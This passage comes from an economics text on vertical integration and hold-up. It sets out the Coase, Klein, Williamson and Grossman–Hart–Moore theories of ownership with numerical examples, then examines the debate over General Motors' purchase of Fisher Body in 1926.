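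Coase and Klein therefore disagree more about what happens as specific investments grow than about the typical case. Klein argues that as these investments grow, firms must rely on longer, more detailed contracts, which cost more when they go wrong. Ownership avoids those costs but weakens the supplier's profit motive. Klein sees no reason for that drawback to get systematically worse as specific investments increase. If he is right, ownership should become more common as they grow, even if most partnerships continue to rely on contracts, as A. O. Smith and General Motors did.

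## What ownership changes and what it cannot

Suppose the newspaper publisher buys the company that prints its paper. The printer becomes an employee, but still knows the press better than anyone else and still wants more money. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out that earlier theories had not explained why a self-interested supplier would behave better as a self-interested employee. Williamson's answer relies on a manager's power to settle disputes, while Grossman and Hart's relies on what each side could do if bargaining broke down.

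### Settling disputes by order

A magazine publisher may want to delay an issue for a late story and print extra copies. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, notes that an independent printer could refuse unless it was paid extra. If the publisher owns the printing works, a manager can order the longer run before the departments agree on whose budget pays for it.

The law supports this authority. Williamson (2005) explains in *The Economics of Governance* that courts will hear a dispute between two firms over prices, delays or poor quality, but not the same dispute between two divisions of one firm. The firm therefore has the final say, and a division cannot hold up a decision by threatening to sue. Williamson calls this regime "forbearance". It applies only to disputes between divisions, so employees can still resign or sue over unpaid wages.

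Coase suggested that firms save money by making fewer contracts. Klein objects that buying a supplier removes at most one contract, since the new owner still needs a contract with every worker. The benefit comes from removing the contract between buyer and supplier. Two divisions of the same firm may still write down prices and delivery dates much as two firms would, but neither can enforce an outdated document against the other.

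### Ownership as bargaining power

Grossman and Hart define ownership as residual control rights, meaning the right to decide how an asset is used in situations the contract does not cover. If a contract covers the first printing of a book but does not mention a second, the owner of the press decides whether to print one.

As in Hart's other models, the publisher and the printer will agree on a second printing whenever it is worthwhile, so ownership affects only how they divide the profit. That division matters because people think about it before they invest.

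The earlier example, in which an investment of *i* creates a value of 20√*i*, shows how this works. When the investor had no outside option, it received half the value, spent 25 and produced a net surplus of 75. Suppose that the partner owned the machine they used, and that the investor now buys it. With the machine, the investor could earn 10√*i* alone. The partner could earn nothing alone. If they still share the gains from cooperation equally, the investor receives:

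10√*i* + ½(20√*i* − 10√*i*) = 15√*i*

This is three quarters of the value, so the investor spends 56.25, as in the earlier table of shares, and the net surplus rises to 93.75. The investor spends more because being able to leave and work alone gets it a better deal, even though it never has to leave.

Even with ownership, the surplus stays below the efficient 100 because the partner still takes a quarter of the value. The partner's gain falls from 50 to 37.50 and the investor's rises from 25 to 56.25, so both would accept any price for the machine between 12.50 and 31.25.

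### Who should own the asset

Suppose the partner can also invest, spending *j* to create a further value of 8√*j*. Without the other side, the machine's owner could produce half the value of its own investment, and the non-owner could produce nothing. Each side then keeps three quarters of the value it creates if it owns the machine, and half if it does not.

| Owner of the machine | Investor spends | Partner spends | Net surplus |
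|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 56.25 | 4 | 105.75 |
| Partner | 25 | 9 | 90 |
| Efficient outcome | 100 | 16 | 116 |

Giving the machine to the partner encourages the partner to invest more, which adds 3 to the surplus, but it discourages the investor, which reduces the surplus by 18.75. The partner's investment matters less, so the partner should not own the machine. If each side has its own machine and both investments matter, Grossman and Hart find that separate ownership may be best, because it gives both sides a moderate incentive to invest rather than one a strong incentive and the other a weak one.

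Someone who invests nothing may still be the best owner. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, imagine a yacht with a chef, a skipper and one customer. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to this customer and nothing to anyone else. The skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree before earning anything from the cuisine. A three-way split would give the chef 80, so the chef does not learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer, expects 120, and learns the cuisine.

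If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would have less reason to make a similar investment, such as learning the history of the local islands. The customer is the better owner because the crew needs the customer's agreement whoever owns the yacht. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains that when one person is indispensable, ownership gives nobody else any power, so it would not strengthen their incentives.

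The same reasoning favours a single owner for assets that are useless apart, such as a railway's track and trains. With two owners, anyone who needs the railway has to reach agreement with both.

Grossman and Hart applied their theory to American insurance. Some agents own their client lists and can move clients to another insurer, while others sell for a company that owns the list. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums for property and casualty insurance, such as car insurance, but only about 12 per cent for life insurance. The theory predicts this difference because good service from an agent does more to win renewals in car insurance, where policies are short and customers make claims. But Howard Marvel had already argued that part of the pattern arises because insurers that advertise heavily want agents who cannot pass the resulting customers to a cheaper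 rival.

More bargaining power can also lead an owner to invest too much. If an owner spends 10 on a change that would let it earn 30 more without its partner, it can expect to get 15 more in bargaining, even if the change adds nothing to what the two produce together. Hart and Moore accept that in such cases some exposure to hold-up can be useful, because it discourages wasteful spending.

### What integration costs

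If owning a supplier only added the power to intervene, a firm could buy all its suppliers and give them orders only when that would help. The combined firm would never do worse than separate firms, and eventually one company would make everything.

In his Nobel lecture, Williamson explains why this plan fails. The new owner would have to promise to let the acquired division keep its profits, but the owner also controls the accounts. If the division's manager cuts costs by $100,000, head office can raise its charge for overheads by $80,000. The manager is unlikely to get a court to reconsider that charge, so the courts' forbearance, which helps managers settle disputes, also makes an owner's promises less credible. Managers who no longer own the machines also have less reason to maintain them, and neglect may take years to show.

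Grossman and Hart reach a similar conclusion from their definition of ownership. An owner cannot promise to use residual control rights only when doing so is efficient, because these are the rights that the parties were unable to list in a contract.

Large firms are also more exposed to internal politics. An internal division with high costs can lobby head office to keep an order that an outside supplier might lose. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called such lobbying "influence activities", and its costs include the time managers spend on it and the bad decisions it produces. Head office can respond with rules about who may approve what, but these rules slow down the decisions that integration was supposed to speed up.

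A firm that buys its supplier may also lose economies of scale, because the supplier's other customers may not want to depend on a competitor. Klein thinks scale helps explain why General Motors did not buy A. O. Smith. Making car frames seems to have involved greater economies of scale than making car bodies, and A. O. Smith supplied several car makers. Frame-making equipment was apparently also less specific to one buyer, which would have made ownership less useful.

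### Making some and buying the rest

Firms can avoid some of these costs by making some of the input they need and buying the rest, which is called tapered integration. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, for example, have owned bottling subsidiaries while also using independent bottlers.

A firm that runs its own plant learns what the work costs. If a supplier blames a price rise on materials, the firm can check the claim against its own bills. It can also move work from the supplier to its own plant, if the plant has enough spare capacity.

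Suppose a firm needs 100 units a day and would pay up to $15 for each. It makes 30 units itself at $12 each and buys 70 from a supplier at $10. The supplier's running costs are $6 a unit. If it raises its price to just under $12, the firm still has no reason to make more units itself, and the supplier earns almost $420 a day above those costs.

If the supplier charged $15, the firm would make as many units as it could itself. If its plant could make 80 units, the supplier would sell only 20 and earn $180, so it would not ask for $15. If the plant could make only 50, the supplier would sell the other 50 and earn $450, so the higher price would be more profitable.

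The firm pays for this protection even when the supplier behaves well. Making 30 units costs it $60 a day more than buying them at $10 each, and keeping idle capacity costs extra. The supplier may also invest less, as it may when the firm has a second source, because it expects the firm to have more bargaining power.

### Skills a firm cannot own

Someone who builds a house on rented land is exposed to hold-up by the landowner, and can remove the problem by buying the land. Ownership can't solve the problem in the same way for human assets, meaning skills and knowledge held by people, because a firm can hire them but cannot own them. Grossman and Hart observe that a client who buys a law firm with only one lawyer may be no better able to get special service than before. The client would own the firm's physical assets, such as its office furniture, but the lawyer could still refuse to provide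 the service.

Klein argues that buying a larger firm gives the buyer some control over human assets. General Motors could not own the brothers who ran Fisher Body, but it took over a whole team's employment contracts when it bought the company. That team held much of the knowledge of how to make car bodies, and kept it as individual workers came and went. The brothers could still threaten to leave, but they could not realistically take every employee with them.

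This security comes from the difficulty of getting many people to act together. Suppose it costs a firm $5,000 to replace one experienced worker, but $10 million to replace all 200 at once, because nobody would be left to train the newcomers. If the workers bargain separately, each can demand at most $5,000 more, or $1 million in total, but together they could demand up to $10 million. Klein accepts that a few key employees could still take the organisation with them. A union can also bring many workers together without anyone moving to a new firm, as in Grout's model. Klein's argument is therefore most convincing for a large team whose members bargain separately.

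Hart and Moore argue that owners have power over workers because they control the machines and other assets the workers need. A firm that owns a workshop can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a firm that buys from the workshop can only stop dealing with the whole business. Workers therefore have more reason to learn what the firm wants if it owns the workshop, because they will have to bargain with it later. For the same reason, the manager of a grocery shop is more likely to follow your wishes if you own the shop than if you are one of its customers.

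*The Firm as a Collection of Assets* also starts from the premise that nobody can buy or sell human capital, so one person influences another by controlling physical capital. This influence depends on how much the other person needs the asset. A chef has to please a yacht's owner if the chef can cook only in that yacht's galley, but not if the chef can cook equally well anywhere. The owner of a machine also has little to gain by dismissing the only person who can operate it.

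Klein criticised Grossman and Hart for treating each firm as if it had only one person in it. Most of Fisher Body's managers were employees both before and after the merger, so a theory of owners' incentives does little to explain theirs. Two years later, Hart and Moore partly answered this criticism by including employees in their model. They found that a merger can improve employees' incentives by giving them one owner to bargain with instead of two. But it can weaken those incentives if the acquired firm's employees still depend on their old boss and now also need the new owner's agreement.

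Both accounts imply that ownership helps least when a firm depends on a few people whose skills are useful elsewhere. The firm may have to offer them better pay or long contracts, train others to do the same work, or automate some of it.

### Could a cleverer contract do the same?

The property-rights theory assumes that people can predict their gains from an investment but cannot write a contract that protects it. In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that these assumptions are hard to reconcile. People who can foresee their payoffs may not need to describe every future product in advance, because they can agree on a procedure that will later make each side reveal what the product is worth.

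For example, suppose a product will be worth 200 to the buyer if the supplier invests 100, and only 100 if the supplier invests 25. Both sides can see which has happened, but a court cannot. Under the contract, the buyer must state the value and pay that amount. If the buyer says 100, the supplier may challenge the statement. If the supplier does, the buyer owes a fine of 60 and can buy the product for 150.

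Only a buyer who values the product at 200 would accept this offer, so accepting it reveals the lie, and the supplier receives both the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the buyer and supplier each pay a fine of 60 to an outsider. A buyer who lied about a product worth 200 would lose 10, while an honest buyer would break even. The supplier can therefore expect to receive the full value and has a reason to invest 100, whoever owns the machines.

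Like the option contract described earlier, this procedure fails if the two sides can renegotiate after a refusal. Hart and Moore based their 1999 reply on this problem. In 2012, Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed that even slight doubts about whether both sides have seen the same facts can make this kind of procedure fail.

These replies help explain why businesses do not seem to rely on such contracts, but they did not fully satisfy Hart. According to an article on VoxEU, Maskin and Tirole's argument radically changed his beliefs and research agenda. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*, the economist Luigi Zingales recalls that Hart, at 60, "had the intellectual courage to admit defeat". The criticism challenges the explanation for why contracts are incomplete, but it does not affect the calculations about ownership where contracts are in fact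 incomplete.

Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) proposed a different explanation, in which a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. Someone who gets less than the best result the contract allows feels cheated and responds by doing the job less well in ways a court cannot punish.

Suppose a contract allows any price from 10 to 20. The buyer hopes to pay 10 and the supplier hopes to receive 20. If they settle on 16, the buyer feels short-changed by 6 and the supplier by 4. Their grievances total 10 at any price in the range. If each side retaliates by doing harm worth a fifth of its grievance, they lose 2 between them. A fixed price of 15 would prevent this, but if the supplier's costs rose to 17, the supplier would refuse to deliver a product that the buyer values at 20, and they would lose a trade worth 3.

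This brings Hart closer to Williamson, because the loss now comes from friction after the contract is signed. It also gives a boss a reason to keep promises that no court would enforce, because employees may feel cheated and work less hard if the boss lets them make a decision and then takes it back.

### From a single owner to a large company

In 1998, Bengt Holmström and John Roberts argued that economists had focused too narrowly on hold-up. They gave the example of Nucor, an American steel maker that relied on one independent company, David J. Joseph, for its scrap metal. The relationship had worked well for more than a decade, although it seemed to expose Nucor to hold-up. Nucor bought the company only in 2008, which shows that a firm can depend heavily on a supplier for years without owning it. Holmström and Roberts thought that the boundaries of firms also depend on other things, such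 as how to motivate employees and share knowledge.

*The Firm as a Subeconomy* adds that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. If ownership exists to motivate individuals, dividing assets among them should often be best, yet employees rarely own the equipment they use. The paper suggests that firms hold assets together because whoever controls the assets also controls which contracts people can make about using them. For instance, a shopping centre's owner can set opening hours for every shop, which would be much harder if each shopkeeper owned a separate part of the building.

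Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *A Theory of Firm Scope*, acknowledge that the property-rights theory seems to describe owner-managed firms better than large companies. When two large companies merge, their chief executives often own little of either one before or after, so the merger cannot motivate them the way buying a machine motivates the investor in the numerical example. In Hart and Holmstrom's alternative theory, ownership determines who makes decisions that affect both businesses. Two separate firms may fail to adopt a common standard because each prefers its own way of working. A single boss can impose the standard, but may do so even when the harm to the people who have to change exceeds the benefit.

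## General Motors and Fisher Body, 1917 to 1926

The best-known example of hold-up in economics involves General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which built bodies for GM's cars. *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* (Langlois, 2018) summarises the main events, which all sides agree on. In 1919 GM bought part of Fisher Body and signed a ten-year contract that made Fisher its exclusive supplier. In 1926 GM bought the rest of the company, but the sides disagree about why.

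### A supplier in demand

Fred Fisher and his five brothers started Fisher Body in Detroit in 1908. Most cars were then open, but the brothers expected people to want closed ones, and in 1910 they built 150 closed bodies for Cadillac. By 1916 the company was the industry's largest body builder. According to Coase, the brothers worried that Ford and GM would start making their own bodies and leave them with only the smaller car makers as customers. So in about 1913 they set up a company to develop their own car engine, and hid the plan by producing an engine for trucks.

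In November 1917 GM agreed to buy substantially all of Fisher's output at cost plus 17.6 per cent, but it too was worried, because the Fishers might not renew on acceptable terms. William Durant, GM's founder, tried to hire the four younger brothers, who refused to split up the family. In 1919 Fisher received its largest order ever for closed bodies, from Ford, and began talks with a group in Cleveland about building bodies for Willys-Overland, another GM competitor. Freeland (2000) points out in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* that GM had neither the plants nor the knowledge to make closed bodies itself.

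### The 1919 agreement

On 25 September 1919 the two companies reached an agreement. GM bought 300,000 new Fisher shares at $92 each, for a total of $27.6 million, and so owned 60 per cent of the company. In return for the brothers' consent, it gave up most of the control that such a stake would normally bring:

| | Chosen by GM | Chosen by the Fishers and their backers |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees voting GM's shares | 2 | 2 |
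| Board of directors | 7 | 7 |
| Executive committee, which ran operations | 2 | 5 |
| Finance committee | 3 | 2 |

For five years, a voting trust held all of GM's shares in Fisher Body and 35,000 of the Fisher brothers' shares. In a voting trust, shareholders hand their votes to trustees for a fixed period. The four trustees, including Fred Fisher, could act only if they all agreed, so he could block any vote that GM wanted to cast.

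The brothers' employment terms ran for the same five years, until 1 October 1924. They had asked to be free to leave whenever they became unhappy, but GM refused. On top of their salaries they received 5 per cent of Fisher's net profits, which came to about $1.1 million in 1923. They also received dividends on their own shares, about a fifth of the company. When a lawyer later described the arrangement as a "trial marriage", Lawrence Fisher agreed.

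The supply contract lasted twice as long, until 1929. It had four main terms:

- **Exclusivity.** GM would buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher, as far as Fisher could make them. Fisher remained free to supply other car makers.
- **Price.** GM would go on paying cost plus 17.6 per cent. Durant had wanted 15 per cent. The definition of cost left out interest on the capital Fisher invested.
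- **Best price.** GM would pay no more than Fisher's other customers paid for similar bodies, and no more than the average price other body makers charged for them.
- **Arbitration.** An arbitrator would settle disputes about price.

Economists generally assume that a court would have enforced this contract. Goldberg (2008), in *Lawyers asleep at the wheel?*, argues that a court would not have, because Fisher's promise was illusory. Klein (2008), in *GM-Fisher*, replies that both companies behaved as if the contract bound them.

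### Five quiet years

Even Klein, who thinks that Fisher later held up GM, accepts that the arrangement worked well until 1924. By Klein's count, Fisher built or bought 14 assembly plants from 1919 to 1924, 12 of them near GM's factories. GM financed at least three of the 14, in St. Louis, Flint and Tarrytown. At a meeting in 1922, Fred Fisher suggested putting body plants on land owned by Chevrolet, a GM division, and leasing them to Fisher Body.

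The two companies came close to separating in the autumn of 1924, when the Fisher brothers' employment terms were about to expire. At the last minute the brothers agreed to stay. They gave up their share of Fisher's profits in exchange for a stake in GM's bonus plan, which they could collect in full only if they remained until 1929. Charles and Lawrence joined Fred on GM's board.

The voting trust expired at the same time, so GM could vote its own shares. Historians disagree about whether the cost-plus price also ended in 1924. A biography of Pierre du Pont, who had followed Durant as GM's president, reports that it did. Klein finds that the documents the biography cites deal only with the brothers' employment. Fisher's directors described the ten-year contract in a letter to shareholders in May 1926, which shows that the contract itself was still running then.

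### The demand shock

Neither company seems to have expected what happened next. GM sold 26 per cent fewer cars in 1924 than the year before, and when its managers renewed the brothers' terms they foresaw little expansion. Output then more than doubled in two years, while buyers across the industry moved to closed cars:

| Year | Vehicles GM produced | Closed cars as a share of the industry |
|---|---|---|
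| 1919 | 391,738 | about 10% |
| 1924 | 587,341 | 43% |
| 1925 | 835,902 | 56% |
| 1926 | 1,234,850 | 72% |

Both trends raised the demand for closed bodies, so Fisher's sales of them to GM grew faster than GM's output. Klein estimates that these sales roughly tripled from 1924 to 1926.

Closed bodies also needed more specialised equipment. In the 1920s they had a wooden frame covered with sheet metal, and each differently shaped panel needed its own dies. GM had begun releasing new models every year, so Fisher had to make dies for all of GM's divisions at once instead of one after another.

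Fisher could not build enough bodies for Chevrolet, which was losing sales as a result by February 1925 and had cut its production schedule by September. Over the same months Fisher spent $600,000 on more space to build bodies for Chrysler and hired about 2,000 workers for that business. The contract allowed this, since it required GM to buy from Fisher but let Fisher sell to anyone. But GM's managers were unhappy that their supplier was expanding for a competitor while they were short of bodies.

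### The quarrel over Flint

GM assembled its Buicks in Flint, Michigan, but Fisher made the bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away. In 1925 GM asked Fisher to build a Buick body plant in Flint. Fisher refused and went on shipping bodies from Detroit.

A new plant in Flint would have saved GM the expense of loading bodies in Detroit, transporting them and unloading them in Flint. But Fisher had reasons to stay in Detroit. Its works there were by far its largest, with more than 3 million square feet of floor space, and also served Chrysler. A Flint plant would be useful mainly to GM, and by the time it opened the supply contract would have only about three years left. After that, GM could threaten to buy elsewhere unless Fisher cut its prices. GM could have lent Fisher the money for the plant, as it had for earlier ones, but Fisher would still have owed repayments after 1929.

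Each side therefore faced some danger of hold-up. GM depended on Fisher until 1929, and Fisher would depend on GM after that if it built the plant. A longer contract might have dealt with Fisher's worry, but the two companies ended the argument by merging.

### The purchase of the remaining 40 per cent

Formal talks began in November 1925. The main difficulty was the price, because Fisher's shares were worth more while GM had to buy bodies on terms that favoured Fisher. Alfred Sloan, by then GM's president, wrote in February 1926 that the price should be based on the future rather than the past, and that "as we go on our position becomes strengthened". Klein takes this to mean that GM's position would improve as the contract approached its end. Sloan also accepted that GM would have to compromise.

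In May, Fisher's directors wrote to shareholders recommending GM's offer. They called the 1919 contract "exceedingly profitable" and noted that GM now bought about 90 per cent of what Fisher made. They also warned that from 1929 GM would be free to build its own bodies or buy them elsewhere.

Fisher shareholders received two-thirds of a GM share for each Fisher share, and the merger took effect on 30 June 1926. By Freeland's figures, GM paid $136 million in stock for shares with a market value of $92.3 million, a premium of about 47 per cent. (Klein puts the payment at about $130 million.) GM might have paid this premium to escape a bad contract or to keep the Fisher brothers, who did not want to give up the family business, and the price alone does not show which.

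GM acted on the Flint plan the day after the merger, announcing a $40 million expansion programme that included $5 million for making bodies in Flint. It bought a factory there from Durant Motors and had it working by November. In 1927 it closed the Detroit plant.

### The hold-up reading of 1978

Klein and colleagues made the case famous in 1978. They argued that the exclusivity clause protected Fisher's investment in equipment for GM's bodies, and that the pricing clauses protected GM in return.

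On this reading, the pricing clauses failed when demand surged. GM thought the price was too high, because Fisher was now making far more bodies with each dollar of capital and still adding 17.6 per cent to the cost of every one. GM also objected to Fisher's refusal to put its plants next to GM's.

The other clauses gave GM little help with either complaint. Fisher could argue that no other customer's bodies were similar enough for the best-price clause to apply, and an arbitrator could do little about a price that followed the agreed formula. The contract did not require Fisher to build in Flint.

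According to the 1978 article, GM found the relationship intolerable by 1924 and began negotiating to buy the rest of Fisher. That date is probably a year too early. The article says that more than 65 per cent of GM's cars had closed bodies in 1924, but that figure was GM's forecast for 1925. The actual share in 1924 was about 45 per cent. Klein has since corrected the figure and now dates the breakdown to 1925.

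### How the price formula could reward waste

In 1988 Klein explained in detail why Fisher would want to keep its plants at a distance from GM's, which the 1978 article had not done. Fisher could charge GM what it spent on wages and transport plus 17.6 per cent, but it could not charge separately for capital. It therefore had a reason to use more labour and transport than necessary, and less equipment.

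To see how this might have worked in Flint, take some invented figures. Suppose that moving Buick bodies from Detroit costs $500,000 a year. A plant in Flint would avoid this expense, but its buildings and machines would cost $300,000 a year more than staying in Detroit. Together the companies would save $200,000 a year by building it. Under the contract, however, each would compare different amounts:

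| Per year | Stay in Detroit | Build in Flint |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher spends on transport | $500,000 | $0 |
| GM pays Fisher for transport | $588,000 | $0 |
| Fisher spends on extra capital | $0 | $300,000 |
| Effect on Fisher | gains $88,000 | loses $300,000 |
| Effect on GM | loses $588,000 | $0 |

Fisher is $388,000 a year better off if it stays in Detroit, although staying wastes $200,000. The table leaves out the 17.6 per cent margin Fisher earned on the bodies themselves. That margin had to pay for Fisher's capital, but Fisher would have received it wherever it made the bodies, so it gave Fisher no reason to build in Flint.

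Most of the $388,000 comes from the cost of the new plant, and only $88,000 from the mark-up on transport. Fisher would therefore have resisted the move even if the contract had allowed no profit on transport. One would expect any supplier to refuse if asked to pay for a new plant itself, whether or not it was trying to exploit the formula.

GM would gain $588,000 a year from the plant, so it could pay Fisher anything between $388,000 and $588,000 a year to build it, and both would be better off. On the hold-up reading, Fisher was waiting for such an offer and eventually got it as the premium GM paid in 1926. After the merger GM bore all the costs, so in the example it would build the plant to save the $200,000 a year.

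The formula treated wages in the same way as transport, so Fisher also had little reason to replace workers with machines.

The complaint about high prices is different, because growth alone could raise Fisher's return on capital under the formula. This part of the contract could have hurt GM even if Fisher had built every plant GM asked for.

### Sloan's testimony

The 1978 account relies mainly on what Sloan told lawyers in 1952 and a court in 1953, almost 30 years after the quarrel. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained when it heard the appeal, the government had brought the case in 1949 over the 23 per cent stake in GM that the chemical company du Pont bought between 1917 and 1919. Fisher's contract was not in dispute, but government lawyers were trying to show that GM had bought Fisher so that Fisher would buy its glass from du Pont. GM was a defendant, so Sloan had good reason to emphasise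 other motives for the purchase.

Sloan testified that as the industry moved to closed cars, the cost-plus contract "became burdensome", and that higher sales made prices "no longer competitive". GM needed a body plant beside each of its assembly plants, but Fisher was "unwilling to put in an investment in these assembly plants". GM already owned 60 per cent of Fisher, but Sloan said that it could not adjust the arrangement because it had to respect the owners of the other 40 per cent, and that buying them out "was a must".

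This supports both complaints in the 1978 article. Evidence from much nearer the time also supports the account of the Flint quarrel. When Coase visited GM in 1932, an executive said that the company had bought Fisher to make sure that body plants stood near its assembly plants. But Sloan described a supplier that would not fund new plants, which is not quite the same as one that chose distant sites to raise its charges. As Coase points out, Sloan said nothing in this testimony about Fisher using too much labour, so that part of the story is inferred from what the price formula would have rewarded.

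## What the Fisher Body case shows: the dispute

In April 2000 the *Journal of Law and Economics* published four articles on why GM bought the rest of Fisher Body. Coase, Freeland, and the economists Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber denied that Fisher had held up GM. Benjamin Klein argued that it had. They drew on much the same documents, mostly from the du Pont antitrust case, so they disagreed less about what happened than about how to interpret it.

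### Where Fisher put its plants

As late as 1998, Klein wrote that Fisher had placed its body plants "far away" from GM's to raise its transport charges. Coase checked the locations and found nine plants from 1922 to 1925 that stood near GM factories and only two that did not. One was a woodworking plant in Memphis, and Fisher acquired the other, in Fleetwood, Pennsylvania, when it bought another body maker.

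Klein found several Fisher Body plants that Coase had missed, but 12 of the 14 plants on Klein's own list for 1919 to 1924 were also near GM factories. Klein replied that these were the years when the contract worked. After the Tarrytown plant of 1924, Fisher added no plant near a GM factory until the merger in June 1926.

This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because it lasted two and a half years at most and Klein's list covers new plants but not extensions to old ones. Freeland notes that Fisher was expanding its facilities for GM in the year before the merger. The claim that Fisher stopped investing therefore depends mainly on its refusal to build in Flint.

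Coase regarded Flint as a disagreement over one plant among many, and thought that Sloan's complaints were about who should pay. Klein answered that Flint became the largest car-body plant in the world. Freeland doubted that a supplier trying to inflate its charges would have picked Buick, because Chevrolet sold more than twice as many closed cars as any other GM division. Klein replied that GM assembled Chevrolets in four places but Buicks in only one, and that the Buick decision happened to come up just as the contract was failing. Klein's points explain why Flint mattered so much to GM, but they do not show whether Fisher was exploiting GM or protecting its business in Detroit.

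By 2007, as Brooks reports, Klein accepted that Fisher had not put any of its plants in the wrong place.

### Whether Fisher used wasteful methods

Klein had also accused Fisher of using too many workers and too few machines. The price formula rewarded this, but nobody has produced evidence that Fisher did it. Freeland found no sign in the documents of a dispute over Fisher's production methods. Brooks adds that the contract required "the most modern, efficient and economical methods", and that a trade journal in 1918 praised Fisher for up-to-date manufacturing and for keeping waste down. However, a court would have struggled to enforce the clause, and praise from 1918 is weak evidence of how Fisher operated in 1925.

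Coase thought it implausible anyway that Fisher would use wasteful methods. Fisher made bodies for other car makers too, and such methods would have cut its profits on that work. GM also chose most of Fisher's finance committee, which had to approve capital spending. Klein replied that the committee could not have forced Fisher to build a plant in Flint when Fisher preferred to keep producing in Detroit.

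In the same article, Klein narrowed the charge of inefficiency to mean that making Buick bodies in Detroit used more labour and transport, and less capital, than making them in a new plant in Flint. On this reading, the charge restates the Flint dispute and is not separate evidence.

Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber raised a more basic objection, that bodies with wooden frames did not require much equipment specific to GM. Klein agreed that these bodies required less than the all-metal bodies of the 1930s, but said they required more than the open bodies they replaced. The car industry's yearly spending on such tooling rose from $12 million in 1921 to $36 million in 1928. Dies were becoming a serious expense, but these figures cover every manufacturer and so don't show how much Fisher had at risk with GM.

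### Who controlled Fisher after 1924

Freeland argues that once the voting trust expired in October 1924, GM could have ended any hold-up by voting its 60 per cent of Fisher's shares, and that its failure to do so suggests there was none.

Klein replies that GM still did not control Fisher. Lawrence Fisher testified that Fisher's own managers went on running the company. Klein suggests this may be because GM did not have a majority on the board or the executive committee, and because the minority shareholders might have sued if GM had cancelled a contract that was so profitable for them. He also argues that GM would have dropped the contract if it could, but this assumes that the contract was hurting GM, which is the point in dispute.

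The risk of a lawsuit is the better argument, because it fits Sloan's testimony that GM had to respect the minority shareholders. Brooks also expects that they would have opposed a move to Flint unless they were compensated. This supports Klein on control, but it also gives Fisher's managers a legitimate reason for refusing to move.

Freeland also argues that the brothers' move to GM's bonus plan in 1924 gave them less reason to enrich Fisher at GM's expense. Klein calculated that their share of the plan amounted to about 1.6 per cent of GM, while they still owned about 20 per cent of Fisher.

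Suppose that Fisher overcharged GM by $1 million. The brothers' shares in Fisher would earn them $200,000. GM would get $600,000 back through its own shares in Fisher, leaving it $400,000 worse off, and the brothers would bear about $6,400 of that loss. Klein is therefore right that they could gain from an overcharge. But GM lost only 40 cents of each dollar it overpaid, so high prices alone were a weaker reason to merge than they appear. By contrast, neither company got back the money spent on unnecessary transport.

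Coase found it "ludicrous" to suppose that the Fisher brothers, in such senior positions at GM, would have acted against the company, or that GM would have promoted them if they had. Klein answered that GM appointed them before the trouble began, and that dismissing them in the middle of a negotiation would have been a different decision from appointing them. Lawrence Fisher's appointment as head of Cadillac does not fit this reply well, because it came in 1925, the year Klein says the contract broke down.

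### Other reasons to buy the company

If Fisher was not holding up GM, GM must have had some other reason to pay so much for it. Freeland gives several, and the first is that GM wanted to keep the Fisher brothers. In March 1926 Sloan wrote to a colleague that any negotiation should put "our present most happy relations with the Fisher group" first. The letter was internal, so Sloan had no need to flatter anyone, and it is hard to reconcile with an intolerable relationship. When du Pont's representatives proposed selling Fisher shares to push down the price, Sloan refused because he thought it might drive the brothers away. But GM could have valued the brothers and still disliked their contract.

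Klein objects that GM's wish to keep working with the brothers explains why it wanted a relationship with them, but not why it wanted to own their company. The merger left them as employees with no long-term contract, so they were less committed to GM than before. The bonus plan did give them a reason to stay until 1929.

Freeland also points to styling. How low a car looked depended on both its body and its chassis, and GM now wanted new models every year. The Pontiac, which GM launched in 1926, shared parts and a chassis with Chevrolet, so the body had to make it look like a different car. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber also make coordination central to their explanation.

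Klein accepts that coordination mattered, but says his critics do not explain why it required ownership. He argues that GM already knew where it wanted the Flint plant, so better information would not have helped. Instead, the merger let GM give instructions rather than renegotiate a rigid contract. This view is fairly close to that of his critics. Ford, which resisted yearly model changes longer than its rivals, bought most of its bodies from outside suppliers until 1939, as both explanations would predict.

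Another possible motive for the merger was to deprive GM's competitors of Fisher bodies. Ford, Hudson, Chrysler and Studebaker stopped buying from Fisher almost immediately afterwards. Freeland reports that Hudson's profits fell from $21.4 million in 1925 to $5.4 million in 1926, largely because it had to buy body plants and bring out new models. Klein replies that other large body makers remained, and that Hudson's market share rose from 6.3 per cent in 1925 to 8.1 per cent in 1927. Both sets of figures can be right, because Hudson may have paid heavily to keep its customers. They also describe the merger's effects, which may differ from its purpose. The evidence on purpose is Lawrence Fisher's testimony that GM wanted all of Fisher's capacity.

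Finally, GM feared that the other 40 per cent of the shares might fall into unfriendly hands. In October 1925, a month before formal talks began, the press reported that William Durant, who had lost control of GM five years earlier, was buying its shares in the hope of regaining control.

### A hold-up by employees

Freeland goes further than Coase and argues that the Fisher brothers did hold up GM, but in 1934, eight years after it bought their company.

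The brothers received about $68 million from the merger, mostly in GM shares, and borrowed against those shares to invest in the stock market. The Depression wiped out their fortune and left them with large debts. In 1931 they sold 500,000 GM shares at $24 each, 300,000 of them to du Pont and the rest to GM's subsidiary Opel. The sale left them with almost no stake in GM apart from the bonus plan.

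By May 1933 the Fisher brothers were asking for options to buy 200,000 GM shares at $40, then the market price. GM and du Pont refused, though GM gave them a larger part in the bonus plan. In March 1934 the brothers threatened to leave "in a body forthwith". Sloan agreed to options on 100,000 shares, although most of the executives present thought the demand was "almost a 'hold up'". Lawyers then advised that neither company could legally grant the options, so senior executives granted them out of their own shares.

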